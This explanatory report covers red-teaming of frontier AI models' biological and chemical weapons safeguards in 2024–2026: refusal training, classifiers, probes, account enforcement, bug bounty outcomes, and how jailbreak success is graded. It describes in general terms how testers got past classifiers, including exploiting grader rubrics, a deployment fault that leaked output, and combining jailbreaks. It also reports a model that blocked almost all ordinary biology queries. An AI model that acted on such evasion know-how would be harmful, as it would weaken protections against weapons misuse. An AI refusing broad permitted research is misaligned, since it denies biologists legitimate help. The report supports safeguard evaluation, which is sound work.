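# How often and how fast testers have broken the biological and chemical weapons safeguards of frontier AI models, 2024–2026

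## How frontier models are guarded against weapons misuse

AI developers use safeguards to try to keep their models from helping anyone make biological or chemical weapons. They put the strictest safeguards on frontier models, the most capable systems, which can now give real help with laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on government tests of more than 30 such systems, the best of which scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about failed experiments. Since 2024, bounty hunters, government testers and automated attackers have tried to get past the safeguards, and some of their results are public.

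A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they believe a novice would need help with many different problems. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes weapons work as skill-intensive and prone to failure, often with one or more bottleneck steps. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that someone without training would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A single leaked answer would leave them stuck at the next step, whereas a universal jailbreak would get them through the later steps too, provided the model's answers stayed detailed and correct. Jailbreaks vary in how many questions they work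 on and in how much they degrade the model's answers.

Anthropic's main analysis assumes that a novice would need more than brief help from a model. It has "provisionally excluded" cases in which a novice quickly gets a good plan from a model and then carries it out alone, and Anthropic says it has no confident view of how likely these are. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's launch announcement, adds that the measures do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or the leak of single, commonly available facts. If brief help is enough, the hours testers need to find a universal jailbreak will overstate the protection.

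### The layers

The innermost layer is trained refusal. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, and the model applies that training to the whole conversation. The weakness is that the attacker is talking to the same system that has to refuse. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that many effective universal jailbreaks against refusal training were public and widely known. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no protection beyond refusal training blocked 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts.

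Smarter models do not necessarily refuse more reliably. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between models' scores on a science benchmark and their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Resistance seemed to depend instead on how much work the developer had put into defence. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that new training made the model's refusals considerably harder to jailbreak than its predecessor's, and taught the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high-risk.

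Classifiers are separate models that check the messages to and from a frontier model and block those they classify as harmful. To build its classifiers, Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Claude then generates many example requests and answers of each kind, in several languages and styles. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples and adds a fixed set of harmless queries to reduce false alarms.

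An input classifier checks user requests and catches openly harmful ones early, with little compute. Because it checks only the request and not the model's reply, it can miss a request that hides its purpose. An output classifier covers part of that gap by checking the reply as the model writes it. It can stop the reply midway, leaving an attacker who got past the input classifier with only a fragment. With both classifiers in place, the share of the 10,000 prompts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.

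Using separate classifiers for questions and answers left a gap, because an answer can look innocent by itself but plainly harmful next to the question that produced it. For the successor system, Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic replaced the pair with one "exchange" classifier that reads question and answer together. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but required 50% more computation. Anthropic therefore added a probe as a first filter that takes little computation. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text. It screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the stronger check. A false alarm from the probe has little effect on the user, because the stronger check makes the final decision.

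Classifiers also cover only the topics their makers choose. Anthropic notes that when Claude Opus 4 launched, its classifiers covered only biological weapons. In tests before the launch, they blocked all the material from an internal trial about planning an attack, 72.3% of a public virology test and 64.6% of a public question set on hazardous knowledge. The public sets exclude the most dangerous questions by design, so Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to block everything in them, and the lower scores are weak evidence of a gap. Classifiers can also fail through outages. If the output classifiers go down and the model keeps answering, Anthropic considers that somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is circulating.

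Account enforcement means detecting, restricting and banning users whose traffic suggests misuse, and it works more slowly than live safeguards. The developer runs larger classifiers over stored conversations. These can be slower and more accurate than the live ones because nobody is waiting for a reply, and they can detect a pattern across many requests that each look ordinary. However, they cannot stop an answer that has already been sent, and they need access to user data. Anthropic made 30 days of data retention a condition of using Claude Fable 5, its most capable widely available model of mid-2026, according to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. For customers who will not share their records, the company is testing monitoring that runs inside the customer's own infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking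 behavior* (2026). OpenAI uses much the same set of safeguards. Its *Path to Astra*, which deals with cyber misuse, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

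Some professionals need answers that the classifiers block, so developers let them apply for an exemption, known as vetted access. Anthropic manually checks whether the organisation is legitimate, how it secures its systems and whether it has followed the usage policy. For approved users, Anthropic relies on this vetting and on continued monitoring to prevent misuse. An impostor could pass the review, or a thief could steal an approved customer's access key. Anthropic considers both unlikely, but it watches for leaked keys and reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on.

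### What the layers cost ordinary users

Anthropic's first prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The reworked version refused about 19 more conversations in a random sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the computing power required. Anthropic reports that the successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added roughly 1% to the computing power required.

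Those averages cover all users, most of whom never ask an AI model about virology. Biologists face more false alarms. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to resist newly found attacks, its false-alarm rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Safeguards became far more burdensome for biologists with the models of 2026. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology queries blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the same question can serve good or bad ends, and that sophisticated actors can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Zvi called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic loosened the safeguards in August. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) put the cut in biology blocks at about 85%, with virology and toxicology still barred. Fable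 5.2, released in November, had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, though its classifiers still stop most biology research tasks and pass them to another model, Opus 5. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but outsiders would need to attack them again to check that.

### The ratings that brought the layers in

Developers added the outer layers when their own tests suggested that a model might be dangerous without them. Anthropic's policy ties each set of protections to a capability threshold. It requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for a model that can "significantly assist" people with a basic science background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These protections must withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

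In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web by itself, as "High" in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution. The label comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. As OpenAI now applies it, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. "Critical", the level above, means a model could help an expert develop a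 highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human.

In September 2026 OpenAI still rated its best model, GPT-6 Astra, High rather than Critical. The model passed the company's marker on three of the four tests for High and none of the four for Critical. The safeguards interfere with the measurement, so these results are hard to interpret. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal and partial answer as a success. The two scores differ by 16 questions, and they don't show how many of those the model could have answered.

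OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, the next version of Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol are also rated High. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), both were less resistant than GPT-6 Astra to attempts to get around their rules in early tests, and OpenAI then adjusted their threshold for refusing.

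Anthropic's current scheme has two levels for chemistry and biology. CB-1 covers meaningful help with known weapons for someone with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, at CB-1 and below CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic made the same judgment about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination*, urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments. The request is reasonable because Anthropic both sells the model and decides which level it has reached. Mythos 5.2 followed in November.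 Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes it as the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards for life-science and cybersecurity work, available only to selected organisations.

All these ratings describe what a model could do for a user without safeguards. Separate tests measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

### Three kinds of figure, and who produces them

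The attack success rate is the share of individual attempts that get a harmful answer. The fall from 86% to 4.4% is measured this way. Developers produce most of these figures, usually with automated attacks. They choose the attacks and have an obvious interest in a low rate at launch. One of OpenAI's test sets for GPT-6 Astra consists of prompts written to jailbreak its earlier models, so those models were bound to score worse than Astra. To its credit, OpenAI discloses this, and it took half the prompts from an attacker program that it had kept out of Astra's training.

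A low success rate per attempt can also understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each try had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be 1 − (1 − 0.044)ⁿ, or about 89% after 50 tries. Real attempts are not independent, and one harmful answer is much less than a universal jailbreak, but the calculation shows why a success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. According to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use.

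Time-to-break is the number of working hours testers need to find a jailbreak that meets a stated standard. The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts needed 10 minutes for one system and over seven hours for another released six months later. The Institute did not name the systems, and it warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request does not show that the answer was accurate or that a novice could use it. The Institute sells no models, but it works in partnership with the companies it tests. The two sides now have a financial link as well, because OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to a new UK AI Biosecurity Lab, alongside £100 million from the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. This funding is not evidence of bias in the Institute's tests, but it is a reason to want other testers too.

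Cost-to-break is the money needed to find such a jailbreak, and it depends heavily on which costs are counted. One estimate comes from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for weaknesses they report. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and estimated that a skilled attacker would need about 50 hours to find one, or $520 an hour. The developer sets that price, so it may not match what an attacker would have to spend. Bounty hunters also have an incentive to stop once they qualify for payment. They might sell a jailbreak to someone else if a black market paid more, and Anthropic says it watches for this.

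## Deciding what counts as a break

The time taken to break a safeguard, a success rate or a bounty price is hard to interpret unless the tester says what counts as a break. The tester has to decide how many harmful questions a jailbreak must get the model to answer, how detailed the answers must be, who grades them, and whether anyone checks that they are correct. These decisions can greatly change the results, even for the same attacks on the same system.

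For example, Anthropic's finding that the exchange classifier more than halved successful jailbreaks compared with the older pair of classifiers depends on what counts as a break. The red-teamers had eight target questions, and Anthropic counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got detailed enough answers to more than five of them. By that standard, the old system had 13 breaks in 695,000 queries and the new one had 2 in 226,000, a drop of 53% per query. If only attacks that got answers to all eight questions count, the old system had four breaks and the new one had one, a drop of 23% per query. These counts are too small for either percentage to be precise.

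### How many questions, and how many jailbreaks

Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of queries. The headline result of its first bounty used a stricter standard: no reported jailbreak got the model to answer all ten target questions. An attack that got nine answers would have met the definition without changing that result. Government testers use the term more broadly. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks as overriding safeguards "across a range of harmful request categories", which need not belong to one domain. Two testers who each report a universal jailbreak may therefore have achieved different things.

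When an attack has to answer every question, the result depends largely on the hardest one. Of the 85 reports Anthropic analysed from the first bounty, more than 30 contained a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. At most four could therefore have passed all ten. Replacing the hardest question with an easier one could change whether the system counts as broken.

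Anthropic recommends choosing questions that a malicious actor would need answered. However, a company that gives its questions to hundreds of outsiders must also ensure that the questions reveal nothing dangerous, and Anthropic chose its ten questions with that in mind. A public bounty may therefore be unable to use the questions that matter most to an attacker.

The tester must also decide whether a single jailbreak has to work on every question. A real attacker can use one jailbreak for some questions and another for the rest. Anthropic allowed for this by combining all the reports from each participant, which raised the best result at its strictest standard from five questions to six. At the looser standard, the participants together got passing answers to all ten questions, and even the hardest question had four. A group that shared its jailbreaks would therefore have done much better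 than any of its members, although it would have had to keep track of which jailbreak to use for each question.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a deployment fault that let users receive up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but a test of the whole product should count it because the attacker still gets the text.

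### How rubric grading works

Anthropic grades answers against a rubric, a checklist of the details a full answer would contain. To make one, Anthropic asks a model without safeguards the target question and collects five answers. A language model lists the key technical points in each answer by topic, then merges the five lists into one rubric, keeping the points that several answers share. A typical answer covers 8 to 18 topics.

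Anthropic next scores the unguarded answers against the merged rubric and calls the average score α. Most unguarded answers cover about two thirds of the topics. α is the baseline for judging an attacker's answer, so an attacker can match an unguarded model without covering the whole rubric.

A grader, also a language model, then gives the attacker's answer one point for each topic it covers. If the answer is disguised, a model first tries to turn it into plain English. In the bounty, an answer passed if it scored at least α/2, rounded up to a whole number of topics. The later tests with eight questions used the same threshold of half the unguarded model's score.

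Anthropic's automated test, which produced the fall from 86% to 4.4%, required an answer to cover fewer topics: α/4, rounded up, with a minimum of two. Suppose the average unguarded answer covers eight of a rubric's 12 topics. An answer then needs four topics in the bounty and two in the automated test, so an answer with three could count as a successful attack only in the automated test. Unlike the bounty, the automated test also required a final language model to confirm that the answer dealt with the original question. Anthropic added this step after its reviewers found that the grader was passing some harmless answers.

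An answer with half the detail may give much less than half the help. Anthropic illustrates this with a simple model of a process in which every step has to succeed. It assumes that a person completes each step 95% of the time with answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, and 50% of the time with half the detail. Over ten steps, the chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, with full answers and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, with half-detail answers. A jailbreak could therefore pass on all ten questions and still leave its user with little chance of success.

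These percentages are assumptions. Anthropic notes that a real novice could ask follow-up questions and recover from some mistakes, so one in a thousand is probably too low. If the model is even roughly right, though, the half-detail bar is cautious and will count some attacks as breaks that would not help anyone much.

The threshold for a break also rises as models improve, because answers are compared with what the model can do without safeguards. Half the detail of a 2026 model's answer could be more useful than all of a 2024 model's answer. A developer could report the same pass rate for both models even though the newer model's passing answers were more dangerous.

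### How a grader can be wrong

A grader can pass an answer that would not help anyone, because the rubric gives credit for mentioning the expected topics even if the answer doesn't explain how to carry out the task. When Anthropic's staff read high-scoring answers from the bounty, they found that many lacked the context a person would need to act on them. Long answers also had an advantage, since they were likely to include some of the expected points by chance. Anthropic concluded that its red-teamers had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the safeguards.

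There is some evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that its own test overstates the attackers' success, though the company has an obvious interest in reaching it. Anthropic ran a random 10% of the queries from the bounty on an unguarded model, and only about 16% of the answers passed. Anthropic thinks this is because red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers, so that even an unguarded model no longer gave the expected answer. Some of the queries were probably exploratory, which would also lower the figure.

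OpenAI found that long answers can also score better on HealthBench, its rubric-graded test of medical advice, without being more useful. It now deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. This would be risky in a jailbreak test, because a long answer with correct instructions is still harmful, and the deduction could make a real break count as a failed attempt.

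The grader can also fail an answer that would help an attacker. The rubric contains only what an unguarded model produced in five attempts, so a correct answer that takes a different approach may earn few points. Every topic is worth one point, regardless of its importance. An attacker stuck on a single step may need only one detail, but an answer that supplies only that detail will fail. The grader may also be unable to read a disguised answer, so Anthropic asked participants to submit a plain version too.

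Anthropic acknowledges that its grading may wrongly pass some answers and wrongly fail others. In the bounty, if a report passed on at least two questions, the company retrieved the original exchanges from its own records and graded them again. This guards against invented or altered answers, but the second grading used the same rubric and would repeat the same mistakes. Outside biologists and chemists could measure the error by grading a random sample of answers without seeing the grader's scores.

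### What a success rate per attempt measures

An attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes. For the automated test, Anthropic generated jailbreak prompts for ten questions about chemical weapons and removed any that failed on a model without safeguards. The 86% and 4.4% are therefore shares of only the prompts that worked on that model.

Anthropic did not filter the bounty queries in this way, and its success rates are far lower. With refusal training alone, about 14% of the sampled queries succeeded, only slightly below the 16% on the unguarded model. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The two tests also differ in subject, model version and threshold for success, so the gap between 4.4% and 0.5% does not show that one set of classifiers is nine times better.

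Testers also have to decide how to count partial answers. An output classifier may stop a reply only after the user has read something harmful. Anthropic checked for this in the automated test by cutting each blocked answer where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 of 10,000 attacks (1.17%), the part the user would have seen was already harmful. A tester who counted every interrupted answer as a success for the safeguards would miss these cases.

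OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra measure how often the model refuses when it runs alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect it in normal use. The closest figure from Anthropic is therefore the 14% of attacks that refusal training blocked by itself, not the roughly 96% that the whole system blocked. Astra refused at high rates on OpenAI's fixed set of prompts, which cover violence and cybersecurity as well as biology. This is good evidence that the model's own resistance to jailbreaks has improved, but it does not show how often an attacker would get through the full product. It also does not show how Astra ranks against Claude, because the two companies used different attacks.

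OpenAI also has a harder test, in which automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its replies. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help, so one failure in 100 attempts counts the same as 100 failures. OpenAI reports that Astra did better on this test than its earlier models, against attackers that it had not used in training.

If attempts are independent, as the earlier formula assumes, an attacker with a 4.4% success rate has roughly even odds of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, since 0.956¹⁶ is about 0.49. To have a 90% chance of resisting all of 100 attempts, a system could fail on only about one attempt in 950.

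OpenAI's card has one outside result in this form, though it covers a different weakness: prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file take control of an AI agent. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra, compared with 27.0% with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are easier to interpret than a bare success rate because they include the number of attempts.

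Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chances. Suppose that one technique in 23 always works and the others never do. The average success rate is still about 4.4%, but an attacker who repeats a useless technique 16 times gains nothing, while one who starts with the right technique succeeds immediately. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account the developer bans after five attempts will do worse. Anthropic's thousands of prompts are not independent either, because they are variations on a limited number of techniques.

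Many attacks can succeed without producing a universal jailbreak. About 440 of the 10,000 attacks worked, but Anthropic found no single technique that got answers to all ten questions. An attacker who gets one answer may have to start again for the next question. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on this difficulty in their planning for biological and chemical misuse, and OpenAI says it is less concerned about one response that gets past one layer of safeguards.

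A patient attacker might still get the answers they need without a universal jailbreak. At a success rate of 4.4% per attempt, each question would take about 23 attempts on average, and ten questions would take about 230. That is not many, especially if the attacker automates them. But the attacker would have to recognise the good answers, and more than 200 blocked requests about weapons are what account enforcement is designed to detect. How well a low success rate protects against a persistent attacker depends on these obstacles, which a test of isolated prompts leaves out.

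### Compliance, accuracy and usable help

The AI Security Institute uses a different standard from Anthropic's. In its published comparison of two systems, its experts looked for a universal attack that produced "a high rate of model compliance" with requests the model should refuse. It says the attacks it found on both systems performed similarly, so a looser standard for one of them does not explain the difference in working time. Its warning that compliance may not indicate risk applies to both results.

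A compliant answer may be wrong or useless to a novice. Rubric grading tests more than compliance because it checks whether the answer contains specific details, but it does not establish accuracy. The rubric comes from an unguarded model's answers, so a mistake that model makes repeatedly can become part of the rubric and earn a point.

Accuracy matters because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Anthropic tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right. With one jailbreak it got 49%, and with the other 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Both jailbreaks could produce compliant answers, but a user of the second would often be following bad advice. Novices usually lack the expertise to spot the errors, so a confident wrong answer could be worse for them than a refusal.

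Anthropic does not find this very reassuring. It thinks the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that damage the model's abilities less. Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect guide to long practical answers, where an error may ruin the rest of the answer or be easy for an expert to correct.

A better measure would start with questions that cover the steps where attackers are most likely to get stuck. Government testers could keep these questions secret more easily than a bounty program can. Specialists would mark the answers for correctness without knowing whether the model was guarded. The tester would publish the results for each question at several levels of detail, along with the number of attempts, so that readers could apply their own standard. It would also run each successful jailbreak on harmless questions with known answers, as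 Anthropic did, to measure how much the jailbreak reduced the model's ability. This last step is easy and reveals nothing dangerous. Finding out whether a novice could use the answers is much harder because it requires trials with human participants.

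## What bug bounties have found

Most of the public evidence on how long outsiders take to find a universal jailbreak comes from bug bounties. Anthropic has run several since 2024, including a challenge open to anyone, and has published figures for many of them. OpenAI has announced four for biological or chemical misuse but appears not to have published the results of any.

### Anthropic's prototype bounty, 2024

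Anthropic ran its first bounty on classifiers with HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, choosing them for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. Of those invited, 183 became active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. Participants had two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

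The testers had help that an attacker would lack. Anthropic described the system's design to them, and for most of the programme it told them which of their answers had passed and let them revise each report once. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. Anthropic paid $95,000 in all, including almost $3,000 to testers who filled in surveys about their working hours.

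The testers sent in 113 reports. Anthropic excluded one universal jailbreak because it relied on a deployment fault, and no other report contained one. Nine reports had passing answers to more than six questions. No tester got more than six answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but the bounty paid for answers with only half that detail, so a group with more incentive to get full detail might have gotten more.

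The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which made it too strict for real use. A classifier that blocks so much will stop many attacks along with harmless requests, and Anthropic could only deploy a more permissive one.

Anthropic estimated how many hours testers spent by dividing its usage logs into fixed blocks of time, counting the blocks in which each tester used the system, and calibrating the totals against the hours that testers reported in the surveys. This gave a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic usually quotes is close to the bottom of that interval. Anthropic warns that the estimate may be too high because it relies on self-reported hours.

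### The public challenge, February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons. The challenge had eight levels with one question each, and an automated grader told participants whether each answer passed. Someone first passed all eight levels on the sixth day, and four participants had done so by the end of the seventh.

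HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the four winners as teams. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline-universal one that needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic offered no prize at the start. On 5 February it promised $10,000 for the first full pass and $20,000 for the first with a universal jailbreak, and it later added awards for the other two winners, bringing the total to $55,000. The five days the safeguards held therefore include about two days before any prize was on offer.

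Hours worked are more informative here than days elapsed. Anthropic estimates that each winner needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Much of that time went on the later questions. After getting answers to seven questions, participants needed at least three more hours of active work to get the eighth, and two never got it. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A jailbreak that works on one question may therefore need a lot of adjustment before it works on the next.

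The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Real attackers have no grader, so they would have to judge an answer themselves or try it out. A developer could also change the classifiers during a real attack, but Anthropic left them alone all week. However, Anthropic warned that the classifiers it planned to deploy might be less robust than the ones in the challenge, because they were smaller and meant to raise fewer false alarms.

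The passing answers were usually less detailed than an unguarded model's. On seven of the eight questions, the average passing answer scored between 59% and 75% of the unguarded model's average. On the second question, it scored slightly higher, with 4.8 points against 4.4. Anthropic thinks much of the gap arose because participants moved on as soon as they passed. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how much detail the same jailbreaks could have produced with more work.

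The usually cited figures for Anthropic's jailbreaking challenge, 339 participants and about 3,700 hours, cover only people who passed at least one level. In all, 13,960 people tried the challenge and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. Anthropic excluded those who passed no level to focus on people with some jailbreaking experience. That makes sense for studying skilled attackers, but it selects participants by their success. It also makes the safeguards look easier to break, with one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours instead of one in more than 10,000.

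Anthropic's 2026 announcement of the successor system described the prototype bounty and the public challenge as a single bounty that produced one universal jailbreak. The two had different participants, questions and classifiers. Combining their hours gives one universal jailbreak in 8,420 hours, which makes the public challenge's classifiers look more than twice as hard to break as they were.

### Later tests of Anthropic's classifiers

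Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty in spring 2025 to test the classifiers it was preparing for ASL-3. Testers attacked the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could earn up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak. The bounty ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic replaced it with a standing programme on the newly released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic published only a brief account of what the testers found. In its safeguards report from that month, it said the bounty and other red-teaming had revealed several jailbreaking methods that could extract harmful information. Most of the answers were much worse than an unguarded model's, though "this has varied", and Anthropic had a remedy for each method. It did not say how many testers took part, how many hours they spent or how many universal jailbreaks they found. The same classifiers had earlier blocked 98.3%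 of the successful attacks saved from a previous bounty, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. That test used fixed attacks, whereas human testers can adapt theirs to a new system.

The Anthropic paper on the successor system describes tests of a "last-generation" system that also guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Red-teamers found the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities mentioned earlier in these tests. Four were universal jailbreaks by the half-detail standard, and these took an average of 27 self-reported hours to find. The description fits the spring bounty, but the paper does not name the exercise. If they were the same exercise, testers broke the ASL-3 classifiers four times, which the brief account from May 2025 does not convey.

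Anthropic then tested the intermediate designs. Testers took 100 hours to find one universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier. Against a two-stage version, which used a small classifier as its first filter instead of a probe, they made 569,000 queries and found five high-risk vulnerabilities, in an average of 33 hours each. None was universal, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

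Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. An attack that gets answers to only six or seven of the eight questions could still be serious if the attacker can find the missing answers elsewhere.

Anthropic changed the rules before testing the last two systems. It raised the top prize to $35,000, shifted rewards towards more universal attacks, and paid a bonus for answers with at least three quarters of the unguarded model's detail. It also replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. The better prizes and extra practice should have helped the testers, which makes the final system's result more impressive. But the new questions could have made the test more difficult if they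 were harder than the old ones.

The standing programme now pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Accepted testers receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers. Anthropic also uses their traffic to check whether its monitoring detects attacks.

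Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. The questions and the details of the safeguards are also confidential. The programme's public page does not give the number of reports or prizes, and testers may not disclose either number.

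### OpenAI's programmes

Testing of ChatGPT agent under OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) began on 29 July 2025. OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of biological red-teamers and considered new applicants. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten biological and chemical questions with one prompt in a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI said it might pay smaller amounts for partial success.

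OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), which began testing on 16 September, kept the ten questions and the prizes but added the condition that the winning prompt must not trigger moderation, so a tester could get all ten answers and still not win. This condition makes the test more realistic, since an attacker who gets the answers but is caught may soon lose the account.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from 23 April to 22 June 2026. It had five questions, all biological, and covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The top prize was still $25,000, but there was no longer a separate prize for using several prompts. With half as many questions, a tester is less likely to be stopped by one that is unusually hard, so a win in this bounty would not be directly comparable to a win in the earlier ones.

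On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the GPT-5.5 bounty a standing private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000. The new prize applied to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. The programme then covered only GPT-5.6, and OpenAI said it would tell testers about later changes.

All four programmes require a non-disclosure agreement. For the first three, OpenAI specifies that the agreement covers every prompt, model answer, finding and communication. None of the announcements says how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anyone won. The larger prize in 2026 doesn't show whether anyone had won before, because OpenAI may have raised it because nobody had, because someone had, or to attract better testers.

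OpenAI's main prizes also set a stricter standard than Anthropic's bounties, because the winner must use a single prompt, whereas Anthropic accepts a general strategy that testers can adapt. Even if OpenAI announced that nobody had won, testers might still have found strategies that Anthropic would count as universal jailbreaks.

| Run by | Programme or system | Testers and effort | Top prize | Published result |
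|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prototype bounty, 2024; ten questions | 405 invited, 183 active; about 4,720 hours | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic | Public challenge, February 2025; eight questions | 339 passed a level; about 3,700 hours | $20,000 | Four full passes: one universal jailbreak, one borderline |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 bounty, spring 2025 | Invitation only; effort not given | $25,000 | Several jailbreaking methods, no count |
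| Anthropic | Last-generation system; eight questions | 695,000 queries | At least $25,000 | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of them universal |
| Anthropic | Exchange classifier; eight questions | 226,000 queries | At least $25,000 | Two high-risk vulnerabilities, one of them universal |
| Anthropic | Two-stage system; eight questions | 569,000 queries | $35,000 | Five high-risk vulnerabilities, none universal; outside experts found universal jailbreaks |
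| Anthropic | Final successor system; eight questions | About 1,736 hours; 198,000 attempts | $35,000 | One high-risk vulnerability, not universal |
| Anthropic | Standing programme, since May 2025 | Invitation only; effort not given | $35,000 | No count on the programme page |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, from July 2025; ten questions | Invitation only; effort not given | $25,000 | None found |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, from September 2025; ten questions | Invitation only; effort not given | $25,000 | None found |
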